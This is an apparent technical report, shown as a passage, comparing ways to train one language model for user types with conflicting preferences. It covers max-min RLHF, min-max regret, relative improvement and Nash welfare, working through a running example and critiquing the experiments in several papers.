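| Common worst outcome, y0 | 3 and 0 | y2 | 75% y2, 25% y3 | 6.25 and 3.25 |
| Reference policy | 7 and 2.67 | y2 | 93% y2, 7% y1 | 7.20 and 2.87 |
| Each type's best outcome | 10 and 4 | y1 or y2 | 60% y2, 40% y1 | 8.20 and 2.20 |

B's regret is 3 points under y1 and A's is 3 points under y2, so y1 and y2 tie. The 40/60 mixture lowers the largest regret to 1.8.

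Max-min depends only on the difference between the two baseline values, which acts as an offset for B relative to A. The three baselines give offsets of 3, 4.33 and 6, all within the range where max-min picks y2, which has 6 as its upper end. A baseline therefore sets the offset but doesn't establish which user is worse off.

### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use min-max regret to train a single language model. They first sort annotators into types by their choices and train a separate policy π_u for each type, with the usual KL penalty. These policies then serve as the baselines:

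R_u(π) = V_u(π_u) − V_u(π)

Nobody needs a reward model to calculate this. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

r(x, y; u) = β · log(π_u(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z_u(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is an offset that drops out of the regret. The developer can replace the reward with the first term. Regret can be negative, because π_u gives up some reward to stay close to the reference policy, and another policy may give up less. The method counts negative regret as zero.

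Minimising the largest regret directly would mean generating responses from the new model throughout training and keeping every type's policy in memory to score them. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore use a cheaper approximation:

1. Start from the reference policy, with equal weights on all types.
2. Weight each annotator's comparisons by the current weights of the types that the annotator probably belongs to, and train the policy on them with DPO for a few batches.
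3. Calculate each type's regret, set its new weight in proportion to exp(η · R_u), where η is a step size, and return to step 2.

Types with high regret get more weight in the next round. Another variant needs even less compute because it trains no new model and only looks for the best random mixture of the existing type policies. In the example, with almost no KL penalty, A's own policy always gives y1 and B's always gives y3. The best mixture gives y1 two thirds of the time and leaves each type with a regret of 2. The mixture never gives y2, the compromise that neither type likes best, although using y2 would reduce the regret to 1.8.

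The experiments used simulated annotators. One dataset drew their choices from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and the other from three invented personalities. On the opinion data, the method's largest regret for any type was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO on the pooled data and 3.54 for picking one of the type policies at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the second result as almost halving regret, which fits the comparison with random picking, but the improvement over ordinary DPO is only 17%. The regrets are also calculated for types that the method inferred (four for the three personalities), using policies it trained for those types, so they don't directly measure how well the final model serves the people in the data.

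The case for regret is strongest when a personal model is a realistic alternative. A type's regret is then what it loses by sharing a model, and the developer spreads that loss among the types. But the rule favours types that have more to lose. A loses 6 points between its best response and its worst, while B loses only 3. The min-max regret policy leaves B with 2.2, down from 2.67 under the reference policy, so training makes B worse off in order to limit A's loss.

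Regret also depends on responses that the model never gives. If we add a response worth 12 to A and −10 to B, the best policy still doesn't use it, but A's best outcome rises from 10 to 12, and the share of y1 in the best mixture rises from 40% to 80%. A type can therefore gain influence by highly valuing a response that the others would never accept. When the baseline is π_u, the KL penalty limits this effect, provided the reference policy rarely gives such responses.

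### Gains as a share of what was possible

Relative improvement uses two baselines at once. It divides a type's gain by the most that the type could have gained:

ρ_u(π) = (V_u(π) − V_u(baseline)) / (V_u(best) − V_u(baseline))

A user's share is their gain over the baseline divided by the largest gain they could get. Adding a constant to a user's rewards leaves both gains unchanged, and rescaling the rewards multiplies both gains by the same number, so neither affects the share. With y0 as the baseline, A could gain at most 7 and B at most 4. A's share is 100% and B's is 25% under y1, compared with 57% and 75% under y2, and 14% and 100% under y3. Among single responses, y2 has the largest minimum share, but a mixture of 81% y2 and 19% y1 raises that minimum from 57% to 65% by giving both users a 65% share.

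Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, propose this rule for statistical predictors that serve several groups, not for language models. They show that it is the solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gave in 1975 to the bargaining problem, in which several parties have to agree on one outcome or fall back on a fixed default. For two groups, it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

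- *Pareto optimality*: no other available outcome is better for one group without being worse for the other.
- *Symmetry*: swapping the groups swaps their results.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the offset or the unit of one group's measurements doesn't affect the choice.
- *Individual monotonicity*: if new options appear and the other group's best outcome stays the same, a group doesn't end up worse off.

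The Nash solution meets the first three but not the last. Suppose the developer finds a new response worth 9.5 to A and 2.5 to B. It is a much better compromise than the earlier options and leaves each type's best outcome unchanged. Nash welfare over y0 switches to it entirely, and B's expected reward falls from 2.83 to 2.5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the share rises from 65% to 72% for both types, so both are better off. An advantage of Nash welfare is that removing an option the model wasn't using never changes its choice, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice can change if that option was some type's best outcome.

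Han and colleagues compare the relative rule with minimising the largest regret, using census data from North Dakota. They predict income from age for white and non-white workers, with the average income as the baseline prediction. Age is about ten times more informative for non-white workers. Minimising the largest regret gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but makes the predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, at −74%. The relative rule gives both groups 57%. Han and colleagues chose this case to make the point, but unequal potential is common in their data. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictive feature, the two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases.

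Dividing by the possible gain gives a type that could gain very little the same claim to its full gain as a type that could gain much more. If the scales are comparable, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, this discards information about the size of gains. With more than two groups, the four conditions also become incompatible, so Han and colleagues use a leximin version with a weaker monotonicity condition.

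### Who chooses the baseline

The developer usually chooses the baseline, and the obvious choice is the reference policy. The developer can already sample from it, and it is what users would have without preference training. Max-min on gains over the reference policy also guarantees that no type of user does worse than under that policy. The reference policy is itself an option and gives every type a gain of zero, so the best policy's smallest gain can't be negative. Han and colleagues prove this for relative improvement, and the same argument works for plain gains. With a KL penalty, each type's gain is at least as large as the penalty.

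The guarantee protects whatever advantage a type has under the reference policy. Suppose that policy gives y1 90% of the time and the other two responses 5% each, so that it is worth 9.55 to A and 1.25 to B. Maximising the smallest gain then leads to a policy with 86% y1 and 14% y2, worth 9.58 to A and 1.28 to B. If the reference policy gives y3 90% of the time instead, the result is 84% y3 and 16% y2, worth 4.49 to A and 3.84 to B. The annotators' choices are identical in both cases, so the developer has settled the conflict between A and B by choosing the examples for the first fine-tuning, perhaps without noticing the conflict.

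Han and colleagues say the baseline should be simple to interpret and fixed in advance, such as predicting the average for everyone. They generally advise against using a predictor that already embodies a compromise between groups. The distance from such a predictor to a group's optimum partly measures an earlier modelling choice, and a group that is happy with the old compromise has no reason to bargain. Han and colleagues accept an existing model as the baseline if it has a clear meaning as the state before an intervention.

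A reference policy meets that last condition in one sense, since it is the model before preference training. But it also reflects whose writing the developer collected and who wrote the fine-tuning examples. It seems a reasonable baseline for promising not to make anyone worse off, but a poor one for deciding who deserves priority. An empty reply or a refusal is easier to defend as a baseline for setting priority where every type of user considers it bad, though using it gives up the guarantee that no one does worse than under the reference policy.

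A developer who maximises the average avoids this dispute, because a baseline, like any other offset, doesn't change which policy is best.

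## Training a model for its worst-off user type

Comparisons can't show which type of user is worst off, but a developer may still have a moral reason to help that type first. The best-known argument comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. He argues that they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they can't assign probabilities to the positions and some may be intolerable. Harsanyi imagined a similar choice but gave each person an equal chance of being anybody, which leads to maximizing average welfare. Amartya Sen suggested refining Rawls's rule to leximin.

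Rawls meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions by goods such as rights and income, not by how much they like an outcome. The principle therefore supports max-min for a language model only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable when bad answers do serious harm, for example when one group can't understand the medical advice it gets. It is much weaker for disagreements about tone or length.

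### From annotators to an update rule

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the original method for training a language model this way. It first has to find the user types. The developer decides how many there are, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the type whose reward model gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices taken together.
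2. Refit each type's reward model to the comparisons made by its current members.

This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. It requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. Offsets don't matter at this stage, because the assignments depend only on choice probabilities. The number of types matters more, because if it is too low, the fit merges a small group into a larger one. The small group then has no reward model of its own, so max-min can't protect it.

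The developer then trains the policy on the max-min objective, less the KL penalty. In each round, the developer estimates every type's expected reward under the current policy and picks the type with the lowest, which can change between rounds. An ordinary reinforcement learning step then updates the policy to increase that type's reward, less the KL penalty, without using the other types' rewards. Because the developer is comparing the levels of separately learned rewards, an offset in one type's reward can change which type is picked.

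### What pooling costs a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem about using a single reward model for everyone. Such a model learns the population's average choice probabilities. If there are two types and type u makes up a share w_u of the population, these averages lie a fraction 1 − w_u of the way from type u's probabilities to the other type's. The model is therefore less accurate for the smaller type.

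The theorem turns this into a bound on what type u loses by getting the pooled model's policy instead of its own best policy, counting the KL penalty in both cases:

loss_u ≥ C · ε_u · (1 − w_u) / β²

C depends on technical properties of the reward model and the policies. ε_u measures how unusual type u is. With two types, it is the distance between their choice probabilities. With more than two, it is how much farther type u is from some other type than any remaining type is.

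The proof has three steps. Different choice probabilities imply different reward parameters, different rewards imply different policies through the exact solution, and any policy other than the type's best one gives that type a lower value of its penalised objective, because the objective has a single peak. The proof has two slips. The final substitution drops a square, so the bound should contain [ε_u · (1 − w_u)]², which is smaller. The step from rewards to policies also omits the log Z terms, and without them two reward functions that differ only by an offset would appear to produce different policies when they produce the same one. Neither slip undermines the general point that pooling hurts a small and unusual type.

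Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't favor max-min over other rules. If two user types have different best policies, no single policy can match both, so under any rule at least one type gets less reward than its own best policy would give it.

### The original experiments

In a small experiment, GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews for simulated annotators. The majority (80%) preferred positive reviews, and the minority (20%) preferred short ones. The model trained with a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min model's reviews were both positive and short. This is an easy test, since a short, positive review satisfies both groups. In a similar demonstration, a simulated vehicle delivered goods to two groups on a grid, and max-min training produced a route that served both.

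The larger experiment used the language model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of user types with opposite preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. In the first pair, one type wanted answers a schoolchild could follow and the other wanted answers only a PhD student could follow. The second pair differed over whether answers should be concise or very informative, and the third over whether they should be friendly or unfriendly. With 30 training users of each type, the method had assigned every user to the correct type after four iterations.

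A single reward model did badly when the groups differed in size. On the first pair, its accuracy in predicting the minority's choices was 70% when the groups were equal and 42%, worse than random guessing, when the majority was ten times larger. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each type's taste, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu model.

| Training | Simple | Expert | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
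|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The 1:1 row is a fairer baseline for max-min than the bottom row, because the max-min models seem to have learned from equal groups. Against the 1:1 row, max-min gains 8 points for the expert type and 3 points or less for all the others. Against the bottom row, it gains between 10 and 15 points for the minority. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts, so its standard error is about 7 points.

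The experiment also changes both the aggregation rule and the reward modelling, because the max-min models have a separate reward model for each type. Max-min did better than the 1:1 baseline for both types in every pair, whereas changing the rule alone would normally help one type and hurt the other. Better reward models may therefore explain much of the improvement. Isolating the effect of max-min would require comparing it with the average of the same two learned rewards, a comparison Chakraborty and colleagues don't report.

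### The weights inside the minimum

Max-min training is equivalent to maximising a weighted average whose weights the developer doesn't choose. The smallest of several numbers equals the lowest weighted average that one can form from them, since all the weight can go on the smallest. The problem is therefore to find

max over π, min over a of Σ_u a_u · V_u(π) − β · KL(π ; π_ref)

where the weights a_u are non-negative and add up to one. The expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the maximum and minimum can change places by a theorem of the mathematician Maurice Sion. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this step to avoid reinforcement learning altogether.

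After the swap, the inner problem is ordinary training on the reward Σ_u a_u · r_u. Its exact solution is

π_a(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_u a_u · r(x, y; u) / β) / Z_a(x)

and the best achievable score is β · E[log Z_a(x)], averaged over prompts. The effective weights are those that make this best score as low as possible. The derivative of the score with respect to a_u is V_u(π_a), so one lowers it by moving weight from types with a high expected reward to types with a low one. The process stops when all types that still have weight share the same, lowest expected reward. Types above that level have a weight of zero.

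In the running example, the reference policy gives y1, y2 and y3 equal probability, and β is 1. The effective weights then depend on type B's offset as follows.

| Points added to B's rewards | Effective weight of A | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5% | 26.0% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 15.8% | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| 6 | 0.48 | 51.2% | 34.8% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Type A gets no weight if the offset is below 1.35 and all the weight if it is above 8.74. Each row shows the best policy for some weighted average of the two types' rewards, but the comparisons fit every row equally well.

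Proposition 3.1 does not strictly apply to MaxMin-RLHF, because MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of expected rewards, but the table shows that the method still has the offset problem.

The effective weights also determine how much of A's reward can be traded for a gain to B, the worst-off type. At the optimum, a further small change to the policy is worthwhile if B's gain times B's weight exceeds A's loss times A's weight. With an offset of 3, a one-point gain for B would justify a loss of up to 3.6 points for A. With no offset, it would justify a loss of any size.

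### How implementations set the level

Wang and colleagues point out that if one type's rewards are lower than every other type's for every response, the best policy depends largely on that type. In that case the minimum is always that type's reward, so the best policy is exactly the one that type would choose for itself, with or without a KL penalty. The first row of the table is an example.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't describe any step that puts the learned rewards on a common level before the loop compares them. Neither does *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which builds on their method. The user type that the loop favours may therefore depend partly on the levels the reward models happened to end up at.

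Wang and colleagues mention the common remedy of subtracting each type's lowest reward for the prompt. Another is Z-normalisation, which subtracts the type's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the mean and deviation come from the reference policy's responses, that policy becomes the baseline. Z-normalisation also discards information about how strongly a type feels. In the example, A's rewards are about twice as spread out as B's, so the division would roughly double the value of B's gains relative to A's.

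Wang and colleagues themselves subtract a different quantity:

r(x, y; u) − β · log E[exp(r(x, y; u) / β)], with the expectation over the reference policy's responses

An offset raises both terms equally, so it cancels, even if it varies between prompts. The second term is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that type u could get for the prompt. With a very small β, this term approaches the type's best reward, and with a very large β, it approaches the type's average reward under the reference policy. This normalisation falls between two of the baselines from the previous section, and β determines where. In the example with β = 1, the normalisation acts like an offset of 5.7 for B and gives A an effective weight of 0.45.

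The normalised reward is the same quantity that Chidambaram and colleagues use to calculate regret, β · log(π_u(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Subtracting the KL penalty from its expectation leaves −β · KL(π ; π_u). Maximising the smallest of these values means finding the policy whose largest divergence from any type's own policy is as small as possible, which is a form of min-max regret that includes the penalty. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the types' policies:

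π(y | x) = Π_u π_u(y | x)^(a_u) / Z(x)

The developer can therefore train one policy per type by any standard method and combine them afterwards. To find the weights, Wang and colleagues sample responses from the reference policy, use them to estimate how the best achievable score changes with each weight, and adjust the weights in small steps. This step requires no reinforcement learning, but all the policies have to stay in memory. If there are only two types and they want different things, both always get a positive weight, because the score is zero when either type has all the weight and negative in between. With three or more types, a type can still get zero weight.

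This happened in an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model and three objectives, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With β = 0.1, the weight on humour was close to zero, apparently because the policy for harmlessness already scored well on humour. The table shows the win rate against the reference model on each method's worst objective, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
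|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF with Z-normalised rewards | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MPO does best on the worst objective, which is the quantity max-min maximizes. MaxMin-RLHF does slightly worse than a simple equal mix, even though the equal mix doesn't target the worst objective. The comparison isn't clean, because the MaxMin-RLHF runs used publicly available reward models while the other two methods combined policies trained on the experiment's own data. At β = 0.1, every method left at least one objective worse off than no preference training did. The three objectives are also qualities of an answer rather than groups of people, although the mathematics is the same.

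### Types with few annotators

Under the average, a user type that makes up 1% of the population has a weight of 1%, so mistakes in its reward model do little damage. Under max-min, its effective weight can be as high as 100%, and the policy may then follow a reward model that was trained on very little data. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the film review experiment with different minority shares. In their version, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive ones with some preference for brevity.

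When the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The majority did even worse, scoring 0.45 at the 1% share. A max-min model trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 for the minority and 0.85 for the majority. A poor estimate of the minority's rewards thus seems to have hurt the majority as well, without much benefit to the minority.

Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the max-min objective but changes the reward models. A shared layer learns a few features of responses from everyone's comparisons, and each type's reward is its own mixture of those features. At the 1% share, this raised both the minority's and the majority's scores to 0.69. They also derive an error bound for each type that depends on the total number of comparisons, not on how many came from that type. That seems too optimistic, because if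 a type had supplied no comparisons, there would be no data from which to learn its mixture.

The results on school mathematics problems are less uniform. Both groups cared about correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step questioning.

| Minority share | Minority score, MaxMin-RLHF | Minority score, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
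| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps when the minority has few comparisons, but separate models do better once the minority has enough of them. With a 20% minority, MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.03 higher for the minority but 0.08 lower for the majority. It did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

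In a third experiment, on dialogue, the majority mainly valued harmlessness and the minority valued only helpfulness. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the majority as the type with the lower reward. By that standard, SharedRep-RLHF did worse than the original method at the 1% share, where the majority scored −0.33 instead of −0.12. But under the model trained on the true rewards, the minority scored lower, with 0.03 against the majority's 0.44. Which type was worst off therefore depended on the model. The scores also come from two public reward models whose zero points are arbitrary.

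Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that the worst-off type is always the one whose own best policy is the most spread out over responses, and they use this to calculate how many comparisons max-min needs. The claim can't be right in general, because an offset leaves every type's own best policy unchanged but can change which type has the lowest reward. In the running example, B's policy is always more spread out than A's, yet A is worst off once B's rewards are 10 points higher. The proof omits the log Z terms, as does the proof of the earlier theorem.

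### Softer minimums and the largest loss

A developer can limit these problems by giving low rewards more weight without giving them all of it. One way is to replace the minimum with

−(1/k) · log Σ_u w_u · exp(−k · V_u(π))

This is close to the average when k is near zero and close to the minimum when k is very large. Each type's effective weight is proportional to w_u · exp(−k · V_u(π)), where w_u is the type's share and V_u(π) is its expected reward. Adding c points to a type's rewards has the same effect on the policy as multiplying its share by exp(−k · c). An unknown offset therefore acts like an unknown weight, and it has a larger effect when k is larger. In the running example with β = 1 and k = 0.1, adding 10 points to B's rewards raises A's effective weight from 0.38 to 0.58. Under the full minimum, the same change raises it from 0 to 1.

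Negative values of α in the power means from the beginning of the report soften the minimum in a similar way. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses this kind of welfare function to decide whose feedback to collect on a fixed budget, and lets the developer prioritize some groups with explicit weights. It proves that once the power is low enough, the max-min allocation is best with or without those weights, so a developer who wants the weights to affect the allocation has to keep the power above that level.

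Group-robust preference optimisation, a method from 2024, avoids offsets by comparing groups' training losses instead of their rewards. As *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* describes it, the method gives the model a label for the user's group and minimises the largest loss of any group. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices, and it depends only on differences in reward between responses. But because the model needs the label, the developer must know each user's group when that user uses the model, so the result isn't strictly a universal policy.

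The largest loss also doesn't always identify the worst-served group. Even a perfect model can't predict inconsistent choices, so each group has a lowest possible loss that depends on how consistent its annotators are. Suppose annotators compare only y1 and y2. Group A prefers y1 by 3 points and group B prefers y2 by 2, which makes the lowest possible average loss 0.19 for A and 0.37 for B. If the model already fits B perfectly, A's loss can almost double from its minimum before it exceeds B's. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees* notes that, in general, a group below the maximum can still be far from its own best. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would fix this, but the developer would have to estimate that minimum.

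### Checking a max-min run

The simplest check is to record which type the loop selects in each round. With small updates, each type's share of the rounds should settle near its effective weight. If the loop selects the same type throughout, the developer has trained a model for that type alone, and should find out whether that type is really worse off or its rewards are just offset from the others'. Adding a few points to one type's rewards and training again will show how much the result depends on the level of those rewards. If the developer has a separate policy for each type, as in MPO, they can recalculate the weights instead of training again, which takes far less compute.

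Developers can detect poor reward estimates by measuring accuracy separately for each user type on comparisons kept out of training. In the Tulu experiment, overall accuracy at a ratio of 10:1 was still 57%, even though accuracy for the minority was 42%. A reward model with low accuracy and a high effective weight is a warning sign, because the policy is then optimising mostly noise.

The developer can measure how much the other types lose by training a second model on the average of the same rewards and comparing each type's results. In the running example with β = 1 and no offset, moving from the average to max-min raises B's expected reward from 2.0 to 3.6 and lowers A's from 8.3 to 5.0. Expressing the effective weights per person also helps. If a type with 5% of users has an effective weight of one half, each of its members counts 19 times as much as anyone else. Some developers might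 accept this ratio for a group at risk of serious harm, but few would for a group that only prefers shorter answers.

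## Training a model on the product of users' rewards

Max-min training can end up giving a single type all the weight. Nash welfare also favours types with low rewards, but every type keeps some influence as long as its reward is positive, which is why researchers often call the product a compromise between the total and equality. With two types, an identity makes the compromise exact. If S is the sum of the two rewards and D is the gap between them, then

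V_A · V_B = (S² − D²) / 4

The product of two users' rewards rises with their total and falls with the gap between them. In the running example, y1 has the largest total, 11, but also a gap of 9. y3 has no gap, but its total is only 8. y2 has the largest product, with a total of 10 and a gap of 4.

Moving points from the better-off type to the worse-off type therefore raises the product if it narrows the gap between them. The Pigou-Dalton principle in economics requires a welfare measure to rise after such a transfer. Fan, Peng and colleagues note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that every power mean with α below 1 satisfies this principle. The average doesn't satisfy it, because it doesn't depend on the gap.

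Adding a constant to everyone's rewards makes the product behave more like the average, because S in the identity grows while D stays the same.

### The weights inside the product

The power-mean family W_α includes the average (α = 1), Nash welfare (α = 0) and, as α approaches minus infinity, max-min. A type's effective weight is proportional to the derivative of W_α with respect to that type's reward, and so to v_u^(α − 1), where v_u is the type's current gain. For Nash welfare, this is one over the gain. At y2, the Nash weights are in the ratio 1/7 to 1/3, or 30% for A and 70% for B.

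| Rule, evaluated at y2 | A's weight | B's weight | Points A may lose per point B gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 1) | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| α = 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Nash (α = 0) | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| α = −1 | 16% | 84% | 5.4 |
| Max-min | 0% | 100% | no limit |

y2 also scores highest on a weighted average with weights of 30% and 70%, with 4.2 against 4 for y3 and 3.7 for y1. But the developer can't set these weights in advance, because they depend on the rewards that the finished policy gives.

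Zhong and colleagues point out that, within this family, the average is the only rule unaffected by adding a different constant to each user's rewards, and Nash welfare is the only one unaffected by multiplying each user's rewards by a different positive constant. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether the developer is less sure of the rewards' zero points or of their units.

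### Training on the logarithm

The simplest way to train on the product is to maximise its logarithm, less the KL penalty:

Σ_u log V_u(π) − β · KL(π ; π_ref)

The derivative of log V_u is the derivative of V_u divided by V_u. In each round, the developer can therefore estimate each type's expected reward under the current policy, divide that type's rewards by the estimate, add up the results and take an ordinary reinforcement learning step. The objective has a single peak, where the policy satisfies

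π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(Σ_u r(x, y; u) / (β · V_u(π))) / Z(x)

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve it by iteration. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the solution in the example assigns probabilities of 9% to y1, 70% to y2 and 21% to y3. The expected reward is then 6.6 for A and 3.0 for B, and their effective weights are 31% and 69%.

Even with the KL penalty, rescaling one user's rewards doesn't change which policy is best, because multiplying all of B's rewards by 10 raises this objective by log 10 for every policy.

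This invariance depends on using the logarithm. The geometric mean, √(V_A · V_B), ranks policies the same way, but multiplying B's rewards by four doubles it, which has the same effect as halving β. With the geometric mean and β = 1, this change raises the probability of y2 from 42% to 51%. A developer who distrusts the scales of users' rewards and uses a KL penalty should therefore train on the logarithm.

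Negative rewards break the rule, since a response worth −6 to both types would have a product of 36 and beat y2, whose product is 21. Zeros are also a problem, because a response worth zero to one type gets a product of zero however good it is for the other. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on games between two players, measures Nash welfare from each player's lowest payoff. In the running example, this would make the gains (6, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 3), so y1 and y3 would both get a product of zero because each is one type's least favourite.

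The reference policy is an especially awkward baseline because every type starts with a gain of zero, which makes the logarithm undefined at the first step. Using the plain product doesn't help, because its derivative multiplies each type's improvement by the other type's gain, so the derivative is zero. Measuring gains from an outcome that is worst for everyone, like Nakamura and Kaneko's origin, avoids this if the reference policy is better than that outcome for every type.

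The best policy can also become hard to compute if the developer applies the product before averaging over runs. Fan and colleagues prefer this order because averaging first can make a policy count as fair even when every run of it is unfair. But they prove that for a sequence of decisions, even finding a close approximation of the best policy is computationally intractable, because the task includes dividing indivisible goods, which is known to be hard. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of each user's rewards and chooses the action that gives the highest welfare once estimated future rewards are added to those totals. The problem doesn't arise for a language model that answers one question at a time, because the developer can treat the product of users' rewards for each response as an ordinary reward. It returns if the model has to be fair over a long series of tasks.

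### Learning the rewards from comparisons

Zhong and colleagues study the whole route from comparisons to a policy. They assume that the data record which party made each comparison, where a party is a person or a group with its own reward function. Party m's reward for a response is

r_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C0

Here φ is a vector of d features of the prompt and response, such as a pretrained model's internal representation of them, and θ_m contains the weight party m gives each feature. The vectors θ_m all lie in the same space of only r dimensions, so comparisons from one party help estimate the rewards of the others.

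C0 is the shared constant that keeps all rewards positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a different value could change which policy is best, and that their guarantees hold only for the chosen value.

The model also assumes that a response with all features equal to zero is worth C0 to every party, which fixes the origin of each party's rewards. Adding the same vector v to the features of every response would change no comparison, because only differences between features matter, but it would shift all of party m's rewards by θ_m · v, a separate offset for each party. There seems to be no reason why a pretrained model's features should satisfy the assumption.

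C0 also limits how far Nash welfare can favour a party. If θ_m · φ lies between −R and R, no party's effective weight can be more than (C0 + R) / (C0 − R) times another's. With C0 = 2R the limit is 3. With C0 = 10R it is about 1.2, so the parties are weighted almost equally, as in the plain average.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit all parties' rewards together by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each party's estimate, form a set of reward parameters that the comparisons don't rule out.
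3. Score each policy by the lowest Nash welfare that any parameters in these sets would give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step makes the method pessimistic, so it doesn't rely on high estimates based on little data. Because the sets are separate and all rewards are positive, the step amounts to replacing each party's expected reward with its lowest plausible value. This tends to give more weight to parties with little data. If B's reward from y2 could be anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5, the method counts it as 1.5, and B's effective weight at y2 rises from 70% to 82%.

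With n comparisons from each of M parties, the learned policy's Nash welfare falls short of the best by at most a constant times

C* · √((r² + d · r² · log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

This bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the parties and the comparisons are varied enough. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses. Zhong and colleagues prove the same bound for average and max-min welfare. The theorems cover only policies that always give the same response to a prompt, and they leave out the KL penalty.

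### What equal rates mean

The shared bound shows that, under these assumptions, the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n under all three rules, so four times as many comparisons halve it. A developer therefore can't reject Nash welfare or max-min on the grounds that the shortfall must shrink at a slower rate under them than under the average.

Despite this bound, the rules may need different amounts of data, because C* depends on the best policy, which differs between rules, and the comparisons may cover one rule's best policy better than another's. The bound also leaves out a constant. The proof converts errors in individual rewards into an error in the geometric mean by multiplying by the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest, (C0 + R) / (C0 − R), which also limits the effective weights. If this ratio is 3, the guarantee is three times weaker than for the average, and matching the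 average's guarantee takes nine times as many comparisons. Letting Nash welfare protect low rewards more strongly therefore weakens its statistical guarantee.

Without a positive lower bound on rewards, even the rate of learning can differ between the product and the geometric mean. If nine types have a reward of 1 and the tenth has 0, the geometric mean is 0. Raising the tenth reward to 0.0001 lifts it to 0.40, so a tiny error in one reward can have a large effect. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options and sees only the rewards from the option it picks. With N agents, the total shortfall in the geometric mean over T rounds must grow as T^((N−1)/N) in the worst case, whereas earlier work had achieved √T for the product. Ignoring constants, reducing the average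 shortfall to 0.1 with ten agents takes 100 rounds for the product and ten billion for the geometric mean.

The product and the geometric mean have the same best policy in this setting. Their learning rates differ because their shortfalls are measured in different units, so a learning rate is little help in judging which rule is fairer. Mandal and Gan (2023) report in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* that the shortfall in the product grows exponentially with the number of agents, but much of this growth also comes from the units, because the product can be as large as H^n when each of n agents can receive up to H.

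### What Nash welfare guarantees by other standards

Mandal and Gan also prove that the Nash policy gives every agent at least 1/n of what the max-min policy would give it. The reason is that, at the Nash policy π_N, a small step towards any other policy π can't raise the sum of the logarithms. This implies

Σ_u V_u(π) / V_u(π_N) ≤ n

No term in the sum is negative, so none can exceed n. Since π can be any policy, the Nash policy gives each type at least 1/n of the most it could get from any policy, which is a stronger result than the theorem states. The Nash policy therefore achieves at least 1/n of the highest possible average and of the highest possible minimum. In the example, it does much better, with 91% of the highest average and 75% of the highest minimum.

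Neither the average nor max-min protects every type in this way. The average can leave a type with nothing, and max-min can deprive a type that is better off. For example, if one response is worth 100 to A and 0.9 to B, and another is worth 1 to each, max-min picks the second, and A gets 1% of its best possible reward.

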